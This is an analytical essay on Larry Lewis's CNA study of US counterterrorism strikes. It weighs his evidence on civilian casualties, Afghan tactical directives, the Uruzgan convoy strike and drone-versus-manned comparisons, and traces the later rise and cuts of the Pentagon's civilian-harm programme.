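# Larry Lewis's study "Improving Lethal Action" and what he drew from it for AI-enabled targeting

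## What is the study, and what problem was it written to solve?

Larry Lewis's *Improving Lethal Action* is a study of how the United States could learn from its counterterrorism strikes, especially those that kill civilians or miss their target. Lewis wrote it at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia. CNA published the 74-page study on 30 September 2014, and it later became Part III of Lewis and Vavrichek's *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016). The study proposes a review every six or twelve months to measure results, look for the causes of failure across many incidents and change guidance accordingly. Lewis holds that US forces had already done this once, in Afghanistan, and that it worked, so much of his case depends on what happened there.

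Lethal action means US operations, mostly airstrikes, meant to kill people the government judges to be terrorist threats. Civilian harm includes death, injury and other damage to civilians, though the study mostly counts deaths because injuries more often go unreported. The two main forms are collateral damage, in which a strike harms civilians near a correctly identified target, and misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they mistake for the enemy. Analysts reconstruct failed or harmful strikes to find their root causes, meaning the factors that contributed to them.

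Lewis trained as a physical chemist. According to his CNA biography, *Larry Lewis*, he spent a decade as project lead and primary author on many of the Defense Department's joint lessons-learned studies. He worked on at least one of them as CNA's field representative to the Joint Staff (Lewis 2017, *Decade of War*). The most relevant of these studies is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of August 2010, which he wrote with Sarah Sewall of Harvard. General David Petraeus, then the commander in Afghanistan, called it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection". Lewis has also advised the State Department on human rights and later directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI.

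### Two action arms and two aims

The study is mainly about the campaign of strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, outside any declared theatre of war. Using press reports collected by the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, Lewis estimated that there were about 100 operations a year from 2010 to 2012 and about half as many in 2013. Over those years, the strikes went from being almost all in Pakistan to being evenly split between the two countries.

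Two organisations carried them out, which the study calls action arms. It names the military but refers to the other only as "another government agency", which press reports identify as the CIA. Lewis separates them by legal authority. Title 10 of the US Code covers the armed forces, and the Armed Services Committees of Congress oversee activities under it. Title 50 covers intelligence work and covert action, in which the government intends to keep its role hidden, and the Intelligence Committees oversee those activities. An appendix by Lewis and Vavrichek warns that the division is not strict, because the military can also act under Title 50 and either organisation can support an operation that the other leads.

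Lewis worries that the split between the two arms hinders learning. They have different doctrine, equipment, secrecy rules and overseers, so a practice that works in one may never reach the other, and no single committee is well placed to compare them. He accepts that each arm probably reviews its own strikes, but objects that no process covers both, "at least publicly". He adds that qualification because he had no access to operational data on Pakistan and Yemen.

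Lewis uses the Presidential Policy Guidance, President Obama's May 2013 rules for lethal action outside areas of active hostilities, as his benchmark. He drew two aims from the public fact sheet. Strikes should be effective against the threat, and they should avoid side effects, above all civilian deaths, that limit US freedom of action or undo progress against terrorist groups. The rules allow lethal action only where no other option, such as capture, is feasible. They are also stricter than the law of war, which permits harm to civilians if it is not excessive relative to the military advantage. Obama's own wording, which Lewis and Vavrichek quote, was "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". The 2014 study paraphrases this as "relative certainty", a weaker standard.

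Lewis's argument for the second aim is largely practical. People who have lost neighbours to a strike are less willing to pass on intelligence and more open to recruiters. Host governments come under pressure to restrict operations, and allies become harder to work with. If the dead were misidentified, the intended target is also still alive. Even false reports do damage. When a Taliban bomb went off early in a southern Afghan city, the Taliban blamed an airstrike by the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). ISAF responded badly, and residents still believed the story a year later.

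General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded ISAF in 2009 and 2010, called the recruiting effect "insurgent math", in which each innocent person killed makes ten new enemies. The figure of ten is a rule of thumb, but some measurement supports the general idea. RFE/RL reported that Jacob Shapiro of Princeton, who wrote *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010) with Condra, Felter and others, told a Washington audience that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one less attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. That result comes from districts where foreign troops were present to be attacked, which was mostly not the case in Pakistan and Yemen. Lewis also cites research suggesting that strikes can deter militants locally, but he doesn't try to estimate the net effect.

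### The Afghan precedent

ISAF's commanders tried to reduce civilian deaths through a series of Tactical Directives, written orders on when and how troops could use force. General Dan McNeill issued the first in June 2007. The Nation (2013), quoting the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, gives its main terms. Troops could call in air or artillery fire on a compound only if they were under fire or imminent threat from it and had no other way to protect themselves and accomplish the mission.

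In August 2008, an airstrike at Azizabad, in Herat province, killed about 90 civilians by the UN's count. The US command at first acknowledged none and later accepted just over thirty. That September, a directive from General David McKiernan removed "accomplish the mission" as a reason for such fire and left only the protection of troops. By Lewis's account, the directives of 2007 and 2008 had a negligible effect on civilian casualties. Commanders had stated what they wanted without knowing how the deaths happened.

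Another strike killed many civilians in Farah province in May 2009; estimates of the dead ranged from 26 to 140. McChrystal issued his own directive in July. Lewis says it did not differ substantively from earlier directives, and he credits the improvement that followed to the emphasis McChrystal and subordinate commanders put on it. McChrystal had told Sewall and Lewis that directives would do little without pressure from the top.

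Two incidents of another kind followed. In September 2009, a strike near Kunduz hit two hijacked fuel tankers while villagers were siphoning fuel from them. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study put the civilian deaths at about 30, and the UN put them at 74. In February 2010, US helicopters attacked a convoy of civilian vehicles in Uruzgan province and killed 23 people. Sewall and Lewis told Petraeus in mid-2010 that the directives shared a shortcoming, and he corrected it in his revision that August. Lewis says this version brought the biggest improvement because it drew on lessons from past incidents.

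The shortcoming is classified, but a fair guess is that ISAF's guidance on airstrikes paid too little attention to targets other than compounds. Lewis writes elsewhere in the study that the guidance concentrated on compounds until 2010, and that Kunduz and Uruzgan showed how many people could die outside them. The Nation, drawing on the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, likewise reports that no directive dealt with other kinds of target until August 2010. If that was the flaw, it makes a good case for Lewis's method. Each earlier revision had responded to the latest disaster, and both Azizabad and Farah involved compounds. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study said that guidance had "essentially 'chased' lessons" from individual incidents.

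A further study in 2011 reviewed several hundred incidents and listed the main causes for each type of operation, including airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery fire and vehicle movements. In response, ISAF changed its guidance and tactics in early 2012. US Central Command rushed more of one type of weapon, which Lewis does not name, to Afghanistan, and the study team wrote most of a handbook for soldiers. In an earlier example Lewis gives, such analysis showed that checkpoint doctrine and much of the equipment addressed a cause of civilian deaths familiar from Bosnia, while most incidents in Afghanistan had a different cause.

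### Testing the Afghan claim

Most of the evidence for this history comes from Lewis. He co-wrote the study that found the flaw, and for the effect of the directives he cites a paper he wrote for the Joint Staff, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). The paper says that ISAF-caused casualties fell after mid-2009 with "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness", but it doesn't include a series of figures that readers could use to check this. It also says that reliable numbers exist only from 2009, so the claim of "negligible effect" in 2007 and 2008 is more a judgement based on continuing disasters than a measurement.

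Some figures did become public. The Los Angeles Times, in *Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise* (2010), published ISAF's internal statistics for roughly the first ten months of 2009 and of 2010:

| Civilians harmed by ISAF | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed, all causes | 144 | 160 |
| Killed by fixed-wing aircraft | 54 | 19 |
| Killed by helicopters | 3 | 37 |
| Wounded | 296 | 235 |
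| Killed and wounded | 440 | 395 |

(The newspaper describes the last row as a count of incidents, but it is exactly the sum of the killed and wounded.)

These numbers complicate a simple success story. Deaths rose by 11%. Deaths from jets and bombers fell by almost two-thirds, but helicopter deaths rose, so the total from the air only went from 57 to 56. However, tens of thousands of extra troops arrived in between and moved into areas that insurgents held. Lewis insists that raw totals mislead unless they are divided by the number of operations, and a nearly flat total during a surge may well mean that deaths per operation fell. The helicopter figure also fits his account of the flaw, since the Uruzgan convoy accounts for 23 of the 37 helicopter deaths, assuming ISAF's tally includes it, and those victims were in vehicles.

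The timing fits less well with his ranking of the directives. Petraeus's version was in force for less than three of the ten months in the 2010 column. UN figures show that deaths from aerial bombing had already fallen before it took effect, from 191 in the first half of 2009 to 69 in the first half of 2010. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network, the UN mission credited McChrystal's July 2009 directive for the fall. This doesn't rule out a larger effect after August 2010, but the directly relevant public figures support ranking the 2009 directive higher.

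The 2009 text also probably did more than repeat the old one with more emphasis. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, as quoted in The Nation, says that McChrystal told units to consider every alternative to bombing a compound, including withdrawal, and to assess the damage after every airstrike. Those instructions changed the content, so the contrast Lewis draws between a year of emphasis and a year of better content, which is important to his argument, seems too simple.

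The trend over a longer period does support Lewis. In *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016) report that ISAF's share of civilian deaths fell from 39% in 2008 to 9% by 2012. They credit leadership, training and feedback from casualty data, but do not separate the effects of the three. However, ISAF's share can fall simply because insurgents kill more people. Kolenda also advised three ISAF commanders and helped to draw up the reforms, so their study is not independent. Independent work came late. In *Recounting the Dead*, Shortland, Sari and Nader (2017) note how little data-driven analysis there had been, and their own data start in 2010, too late for a comparison with the years before the reforms.

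Lewis's claim about special operations forces is even less well supported. He writes that changes they made between 2010 and 2012 reduced civilian casualties while improving mission success. Where he cites a source for both results, it is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which dates from August 2010 and so cannot document results from the next two years.

Commanders, troop numbers, training and tactics all changed in the same few years, and nobody has published an analysis that isolates the effect of any one directive. It seems fairly safe to say that ISAF killed fewer civilians relative to the amount of fighting it did, and that analysis across incidents exposed a gap that several rounds of revision had missed. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from closing that gap.

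### Lessons that did not travel

Even if the Afghan reforms worked as well as Lewis believes, they came in the war's eighth year and later, and he argues that they were not adopted in other operations. He gives three examples of lessons from one operation that were not applied in another.

Lewis's first example is escalation of force, the military's term for moving from warnings to shots when, for example, a car fails to stop at a checkpoint. In Iraq such incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, and US forces changed their practice that year. The lessons did not appear to reach Afghanistan, where troops had to work out much of the same thing again. His second example is Libya in 2011, where NATO conducted its air campaign without the Afghan lessons on airstrikes. His source is the minutes of a briefing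 that the Libya operation gave to ISAF in January 2012, after the campaign ended.

The third and weakest is a shooting in the Persian Gulf. The 2014 study dates it to August 2013, but Lewis had already mentioned it in his paper of April 2013, and the 2016 book corrects the date to July 2012. The USNS Rappahannock, a refuelling ship, fired on a small boat off Dubai, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three, as DW reported in *Shooting in Persian Gulf* (2012). A Navy investigation found that the sailors had acted within their rules of engagement, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013). That finding is consistent with Lewis's point that forces can obey the rules and still kill people they could have spared. But he offers no evidence that the crew lacked training based on experience in Afghanistan, or that such training would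 have changed the outcome. In his 2013 paper, he had claimed only that the incident suggested the lessons applied beyond Afghanistan.

Lewis and Sewall's explanation in 2010 was that no person or organisation in the Defense Department was responsible for looking at civilian casualties as a whole. In Pakistan and Yemen, the same gap existed across two organisations, with much more secrecy.

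## How does the proposed learning loop work, and was it adopted?

Lewis proposes a review in three steps, which he calls context (measuring results), causes (explaining failures) and conduct (changing guidance, training and tactics). The steps form a learning loop, which analysts would repeat every six or twelve months because enemies adapt and new tactics bring new problems. Between 2018 and early 2025, the Pentagon set up much of what such a loop requires, but it has since dismantled most of it. There is no public sign that anyone ever ran the full loop on the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen.

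### Measuring the strikes

In the context step, Lewis wants analysts to track both aims of the Presidential Policy Guidance. To measure success, they would record how often strikes kill their intended target, how many militants die per strike, and, as far as intelligence allows, which plots the strikes disrupted. They would also count the targets that forces wanted to hit but couldn't, separating those with too little intelligence from those the rules put off limits. Breaking the results down by target type, operation type and action arm would show where the problems are.

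Lewis warns that raw totals of civilian harm can mislead. If civilian casualties fall by 10% while the number of operations falls by half, for example, the average operation causes 1.8 times as many civilian casualties as before (0.9 divided by 0.5). A commander could still announce progress, as Lewis says ISAF did when its yearly total went down.

He therefore uses three rates, which fit together as follows:

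Deaths per operation = share of operations that kill civilians × deaths in each such operation

His figures for Pakistan and Yemen come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that compiles reports of strikes. The figures cover both campaigns from their start to mid-July 2014 and use the Bureau's minimum estimates.

| | Pakistan | Yemen |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 384 | 176 |
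| Operations that killed civilians | 73 (19%) | 27 (15%) |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 152 |
| Deaths per operation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Deaths per operation that killed civilians | 5.7 | 5.6 |

(Lewis prints 5.6 for both countries in the last row, but 416 divided by 73 is 5.7.)

The campaign in Pakistan killed almost three times as many civilians as the other campaign, mostly because it involved more strikes. The number of civilians killed per strike was similar in both.

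### The report card

Lewis then combines the two aims in a report card for senior officials. He measures success by the share of operations that killed a senior leader, and civilian harm by the share that killed any civilians. A year is green if both measures improved or held steady, yellow if only one did, and red if neither did. The figures below are changes from the year before, in percentage points.

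| | Killed a senior leader | Killed civilians | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 2012 | +5 | +4 | Yellow |
| Pakistan 2013 | +21 | −13 | Green |
| Pakistan 2014 | −33 | −7 | Yellow |
| Yemen 2012 | −18 | −14 | Yellow |
| Yemen 2013 | −9 | +5 | Red |
| Yemen 2014 | −23 | +5 | Red |

Only Pakistan in 2013 improved on both aims. Lewis suggests a review could reasonably start with Yemen, where the share of operations killing civilians rose from about 10% in 2012 to 20% in 2014.

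Lewis presents the card as an illustration and says an official review should redo it with operational data. His caution is justified, because a few strikes could change the grades. There were only about 50 strikes in 2013 across both countries. If each country had about half, a single strike would move its rate by roughly four points, so each of Yemen's five-point rises could be due to one or two strikes. The 2014 figures also cover only part of the year. Lewis reports no strikes in Pakistan in the first six months, so its 2014 grade depends on a handful of strikes that summer.

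The card shows Pakistan's civilian rate falling by seven points in 2014, but Lewis writes elsewhere in the study that it had already reached zero in 2013, so one of the figures must be wrong. The grade would be yellow either way, because holding steady counts as meeting the aim.

Lewis gave Yemen a red grade for 2014, but he would have given it a yellow if he had graded on deaths per operation. More operations killed civilians that year, but each of these killed fewer people on average, about 1.5. Deaths per operation therefore fell to 0.3, the lowest figure in his series for Yemen.

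The measure of success is probably the weakest part. It comes from a different database, kept by the New America Foundation, and counts only the deaths of people the foundation classed as senior leaders. A strike that killed its intended target, a mid-level bomb-maker, would count as a failure. The rate would also drop if the United States chose to target lower ranks, or if few senior leaders were left to find. Lewis notes that officials could use other measures if they had the operational data.

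### Do the two aims conflict?

Lewis says that in counterterrorism operations in Afghanistan, civilian protection and mission effectiveness tended to improve together, contrary to the common assumption that more careful forces kill fewer of the people they are after. He plausibly reasons that better pattern-of-life analysis, which tells forces what is normal for a person or place, makes them less likely to attack the wrong people and so more likely to hit the right ones. Better intelligence and coordination help in the same way. He adds that both are unlikely to improve together unless forces work at it deliberately.

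Lewis's graph for this contains no data, just two points, A and B, on axes marked only "better" and "worse". The worked example that follows uses invented numbers.

Lewis's real figures, from Pakistan and Yemen, give the claim little support. Both aims improved in only one of the six country-years. If the test is only whether the two aims move together, Yemen in 2013 and 2014 also supports him, because both got worse. That makes three country-years for the claim and three against, which is what coin flips would give on average. But each figure is based on so few strikes that the data can't refute the claim either.

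Rates per strike can also make caution look better than it is. If forces hold fire unless they are nearly certain, they will hit the right person more often and kill fewer civilians per strike, even if more wanted people get away. Lewis wants the targets that forces never struck to be counted as well, so that these escapes are included, but he had no public data on them.

The claim also seems more likely to hold for misidentification than for collateral damage. Knowing who is in a car helps with both aims, but when the intended target is at home with his family, protecting the family may mean not striking.

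Some senior officers agree with Lewis. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the Pentagon's civilian protection programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, replied that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal" and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentification. Central Command was defending its own staff and gave an opinion rather than a measurement, but its answer was the opposite of what Hegseth had expected to hear.

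### From causes to new guidance

In the causes step, analysts reconstruct each failed or harmful strike from operational records and from outside sources such as the UN, the Red Cross, charities and the press. They then pool the root causes and look for ones that recur.

An ordinary after-action report covers one incident, and its lessons often stay within the unit. Investigations ordered by commanders were the best source Lewis's teams had in Afghanistan, because investigators generally interviewed all the US government personnel involved. But the investigations were meant to assign fault, and different investigators examined different things, which made some causes hard to compare across incidents. Lewis wants standard reporting requirements to fix this, and points to a checklist in an Army manual that came out of the Afghan work.

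Analyzing incidents together can show that a factor which looked minor in one contributed to many. Lewis's teams found the gaps in ISAF's guidance and in checkpoint doctrine this way.

In *We Need an Independent Review of Drone Strikes*, Lewis (2015) applied the same argument to a new case. In January 2015, a US drone strike killed American and Italian hostages. US forces did not know exactly whom they were targeting, and their surveillance had failed to detect the hostages. President Obama promised an investigation to learn from the incident. Lewis replied that US forces in Afghanistan had taken that approach between 2006 and 2009, and similar incidents had kept happening. Eight months after his study, he was still asking for an independent review of many strikes at once.

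Lewis wants outsiders to do this work because forces don't think to check some of their assumptions about their own operations, including about which of the dead were civilians. An outside team could also compare the two action arms. It would need full operational data, since public sources rarely reveal which unit carried out a strike or how. Lewis has an interest in this proposal because CNA does this kind of work, and it later listed the Pentagon's civilian protection centre among its clients. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and the Joint Civilian Casualty Study is a fair example of outsiders finding something insiders had missed.

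Lewis reconstructs only the strikes that went wrong, which weakens the method. If poor communication contributed to most of them, analysts still couldn't tell how much it matters without knowing how often communication was just as poor in strikes that went well. The context step helps with factors that military forces record for every strike, such as the type of target, but not with factors that only a reconstruction reveals.

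Repeating the loop partly makes up for this. In the conduct step, analysts turn the causes into specific changes, such as rules for a neglected type of target, higher intelligence requirements, better training or a different weapon or action arm. If they picked the wrong cause, the next round of measurement should show little improvement. But this check needs many strikes. The 2011 study in Afghanistan had several hundred incidents. At the pace of 2013, six months in Yemen would bring about a dozen strikes, too few to detect anything but a dramatic change.

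### What Lewis recommended and what followed

Lewis made four main recommendations in 2014:

- The government should sponsor an independent review of lethal action outside declared theatres of war, with full access to the data, and share the lessons across both action arms and their overseers.
- The Office of the Secretary of Defense should have a policy post for reducing civilian harm, which would also be the contact point for the Red Cross, the UN and charities.
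- The Defense Department should build up standing expertise, including analysts to support operational staffs.
- Any other agency that uses lethal force should take similar measures.

The first official step came in July 2016, when Obama issued Executive Order 13732. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the order required the department to review or investigate incidents with civilian casualties, consider information from all relevant sources and act to prevent future incidents. Forces had long been reviewing incidents, but Lewis complained that they did so one at a time.

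Congress came closer to adopting his second recommendation. A defence law for fiscal year 2019 required the Pentagon to make a senior civilian official responsible for policy on civilian casualties, including identifying their causes, sharing lessons and talking regularly to outside groups. In October 2018, the department added this job to the existing duties of the Deputy Under Secretary for Policy.

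The biggest changes followed a run of critical studies and press investigations in 2021 and 2022. In January 2022, researchers from RAND and CNA published an independent assessment of the Pentagon's policies on civilian casualties. It found that commands planning for a major war were unprepared to deal with civilian harm, according to *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In August 2022, the Pentagon issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of fiscal year 2025. The plan initially called for 166 full-time posts. Congress also wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The centre opened in April 2023 with five military staff, according to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025). Its tasks included supporting commands,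 helping to shape doctrine and doing research.

This looks much like the standing expertise Lewis had asked for, but the evidence for his influence is limited. Pentagon officials told GAO that nine studies were fundamental to the plan. *Improving Lethal Action* was not among them, but the 2013 paper Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff was, and the plan adopted that paper's recommendation to put material on civilian casualties into joint doctrine. Lewis did work on the plan once it existed. A Pentagon policy office requested *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) to support one of the plan's objectives.

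The plan also fell short of the proposed loop. It covered only the Defense Department, so it could not pool data on military and CIA strikes, and it lacked a working version of the context step. Some officials told GAO that they did not know what would count as improvement. GAO recommended performance goals and measures, but the department rejected the recommendation.

A shared database with standard reports on every incident of civilian harm was the part closest to Lewis's method. It would have made pooling the reports much easier and was due to go into use on 1 October 2025.

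### The cuts and what is left

The DoD Office of Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Some of the delay came from the programme's slow hiring and from the steering committee, which took until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, to settle which offices were responsible for which actions.

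That February, the acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan. Hegseth let commanders choose whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Defense One reported that nine chose the 65% cut and two asked to keep everything.

Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but the programme's steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped funding the database before it went into use, and staff left or moved to other jobs. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. The programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen by the start of the war with Iran in early 2026, and its staff at Central Command fell from 16 to one.

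Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and still had nine in July 2026. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

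It's hard to say how many people died because of the cuts. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the civilian toll over the previous year. That is an informed judgement, but nobody has published an analysis that tests it. In its casualty report for 2025, the Pentagon confirmed that its spring air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, mostly in two strikes, and wounded 243. But the military has not accounted for dozens of that year's victims, according to Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*.

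As of May 2026, the law still required the department to have a policy on civilian casualties, comply with it and operate the centre, although the department had asked Congress to repeal the last requirement. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy and recommended a plan to fix this. The department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that it needed such a plan.

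Colby had nevertheless proposed a partial revival in April 2026, with 70 full-time staff and new teams at the regional commands. His memo justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims. Research into why strikes go wrong would fall mainly to the centre, which his proposal would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported in late August that the revival could happen soon. In September, the United States sent no delegation when an international group on protecting civilians, which it had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

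## Why do strikes hit the wrong people?

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to Lewis's 2018 CNA report on autonomous weapons. The report's summary doesn't name the data behind this figure. It probably comes from the incident reviews Lewis had worked on for the military. The records of those reviews are classified, so outsiders can't check it. The figure also covers every kind of US operation, and one of the report's examples is a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. The share could be quite different for airstrikes alone, or for Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States mostly had no ground troops near its targets.

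In another case, in Kunar province in 2011, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and attacked in what they believed was self-defence. Insurgents were attacking coalition forces in the area daily.

A smaller or more accurate weapon would not have helped the girls. Such weapons reduce collateral damage, but they don't protect people forces have wrongly targeted. The legal limit on excessive civilian harm doesn't protect them either, because a commander who believes everyone in view is a fighter sees no civilian harm to weigh.

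Collateral damage has its own causes. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a study of US military records, lists unnoticed civilians, civilians who entered the area after a weapon was on its way, secondary explosions, and errors in weighing the expected harm.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Lewis uses the convoy strike in Uruzgan, which killed 23 people, to show how to reconstruct an incident. He chose it because the military had released detailed documents about it. A US Special Forces team, with Afghan soldiers and police, had flown into the west of the province for a daylight search. While they waited for dawn, they received intelligence that enemy fighters were going to attack them. The crew of a Predator drone spotted two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed these were the fighters.

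The crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, followed the SUVs for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined them. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 km from the team. Trained imagery analysts at a base in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat channel, including three possible weapons and two children. The ground team couldn't see the chat and depended on the Predator crew to pass the messages on. What the crew told them was often different:

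| What the analysts reported | What the crew told the ground team |
|---|---|
| Children, also described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military aged males" |
| The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area | The vehicles might be flanking the team |
| Nothing about two weapons in a particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in it |

After further intelligence about a possible ambush, the team called for an airstrike. The crew told the pilots of the OH-58 helicopters about weapons and military-age males, but not about children. The helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individual people. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and radioed that there might be civilian casualties. The team's headquarters in Kandahar heard this but waited for confirmation before telling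 ISAF, and the wait delayed the official response by many hours.

Apart from ISAF's focus on compounds, Lewis identifies six root causes:

- The team knew that enemy fighters were around but had no means of finding them. That left the SUVs as the obvious suspects.
- Important facts didn't reach the people who needed them. The headquarters in Kandahar could read the analysts' chat, so the word "children" was available to the team's own superiors.
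- The Predator crew had no training in interpreting imagery but overruled the analysts, who did. The ground team took the crew's descriptions to be the product of the whole system of analysis behind the drone.
- The crew treated the pickup as hostile through "guilt by association", in their own words. Lewis says this broke both the rules of engagement and the law of war.
- The crew was eager to fire. One member said "I really doubt that 'children' call", and another remark was that the truck "would make a beautiful target".
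- The US definition of an "imminent" threat did not require the threat to be immediate. This let the team claim self-defence against vehicles that were miles and hours away. The military's investigation found "no urgent need" to attack them.

Lewis fits these causes into the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it. Usually, when a problem gets through one slice, another stops it. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up.

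The model captures the fact that no single error was enough to cause the strike. But it also suggests that the errors were unrelated and coincided by chance, which doesn't fit Uruzgan very well. The crew decided early that the vehicles were hostile, and every report from the analysts then had to pass through the crew. More analysts or another hour of watching would probably have made little difference. Lewis's suggestion to include the analysts in voice communications addresses the problem more directly, because it would give the ground team a source that the crew couldn't edit.

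### Are drones worse than other aircraft?

In 2013, Lewis completed a study for the Joint Staff called *Drone Strikes: Civilian Casualty Considerations*. Only its executive summary is public. The geographer Derek Gregory quotes the main result on his blog, Geographical Imaginations: from mid-2010 to mid-2011, drone strikes in Afghanistan were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement" than strikes by manned aircraft.

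According to the same summary, drones and manned aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident". Gregory asked how an incident differed from an engagement, since defenders of drones would cite one figure and critics the other. Lewis's 2014 study suggests an answer, as it uses "civilian casualty incident" to mean an operation in which civilians were harmed. If the 2013 study used the term in the same way, drones harmed civilians about ten times as often, but with a similar number of casualties per incident. The average drone strike would then have caused about ten times as many civilian casualties.

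The tenfold difference is in the rate per engagement, although The Guardian's report could be taken to mean total casualties. According to Geographical Imaginations, drones accounted for only 5% to 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in this period. If weapon releases are a fair guide to the number of engagements, a tenfold rate would make drones responsible for somewhat over a third of the incidents, which is still very high for such a small share of the strikes.

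Lewis pooled the causes of the drone incidents and found three that recurred:

- Drone operators and imagery analysts had too little training in pattern of life, in telling civilians from fighters, and in waiting before they fired.
- Drone operations spread the work across several places, so messages went astray. Someone often knew a fact that would have stopped the strike. Lewis notes the same problem in friendly-fire cases such as the Patriot missile battery that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003.
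- Crews knew too little about the area around the target. They also tended to use small weapons to limit collateral damage, but these didn't always kill the target the first time. Crews then fired again, sometimes when civilians had come to help the wounded.

These causes are plausible, and nobody would discover the misuse of small weapons by looking at a drone's specifications. Lewis makes this point in response to a 2014 task force of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, which said that criticism of drones for excessive civilian casualties had "little basis in fact". The task force cited drones' precise weapons and ability to watch a target for a long time. Lewis agrees that drones have these advantages but says that training, tactics and communications also matter.

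In an earlier paper, Lewis recommended higher-resolution imagery and night-vision devices for judging hostile intent. Gregory doubts that better equipment would solve the problem, which he thinks lies in interpreting the images. He argues that high-resolution video makes drone crews feel close to the troops they are supporting, even from thousands of miles away, and so inclines them to see nearby Afghans as a threat. But the two are fairly close on the causes of drone incidents, since Lewis mostly blames training and communications. Uruzgan fits Gregory's account well, although one case can't show that feeling close to the troops misled the crew.

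Uruzgan also shows how hard it is to define a "drone strike". Helicopters fired, so a comparison that sorts strikes by the aircraft that fired would count Uruzgan against manned aircraft, even though a drone crew made the mistake. Gregory points out that many strikes by manned aircraft relied on drones to watch the target. If some of these went wrong for the same reason, the tenfold figure understates the problem with drone surveillance.

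Other factors could make drones look worse than they are. Crews may have used drones more often against individuals who lived among civilians, while jets supported troops under fire in emptier places. A drone that stays to watch after a strike may also be more likely to detect civilian deaths. A proper comparison would adjust for the type of mission and target, but the military hasn't released the data, or even said how many incidents the ratio is based on.

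Lewis does not claim that drones are always ten times worse. He says the causes he found can be fixed, and the 2013 summary cautions that forces and procedures in Afghanistan can differ from those elsewhere. His April 2014 paper on Pakistan supports this caution. According to CNA's summary, drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. If similar aircraft produce different results in different campaigns, the results must depend heavily on how and where forces use them.

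### The comparison in Yemen

Lewis's 2014 study also includes evidence from Yemen. He divided the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's list of US operations there into confirmed drone strikes and other operations, and found that the drone strikes were almost four times as likely to kill civilians.

This comparison contains a mistake. Lewis mentions a single incident in 2009 that killed 44 civilians, but his "other operations" killed only 28 in all, so he must have counted the incident as a drone strike. In fact, a US Navy vessel fired at least one Tomahawk cruise missile carrying cluster bombs at the hamlet of al-Majala on 17 December 2009, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The civilian massacre the US neither confirms nor denies* (2012). The attack killed 41 civilians, 22 of them children, and three more people died later when they stepped on unexploded bomblets. The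 strike log in the Bureau's *Yemen* lists cruise missile attacks separately from drone strikes.

Moving this one attack to the other column changes the results as follows:

| | Confirmed drone strikes | Other operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Lewis's figures** | | |
| Operations that killed civilians | 19 of 69 (28%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |
| Civilians killed | 124 | 28 |
| Deaths per operation that killed civilians | 6.5 | 3.5 |
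| **With al-Majala moved** | | |
| Operations that killed civilians | 18 of 68 (26%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Civilians killed | 80 | 72 |
| Deaths per operation that killed civilians | 4.4 | 8.0 |

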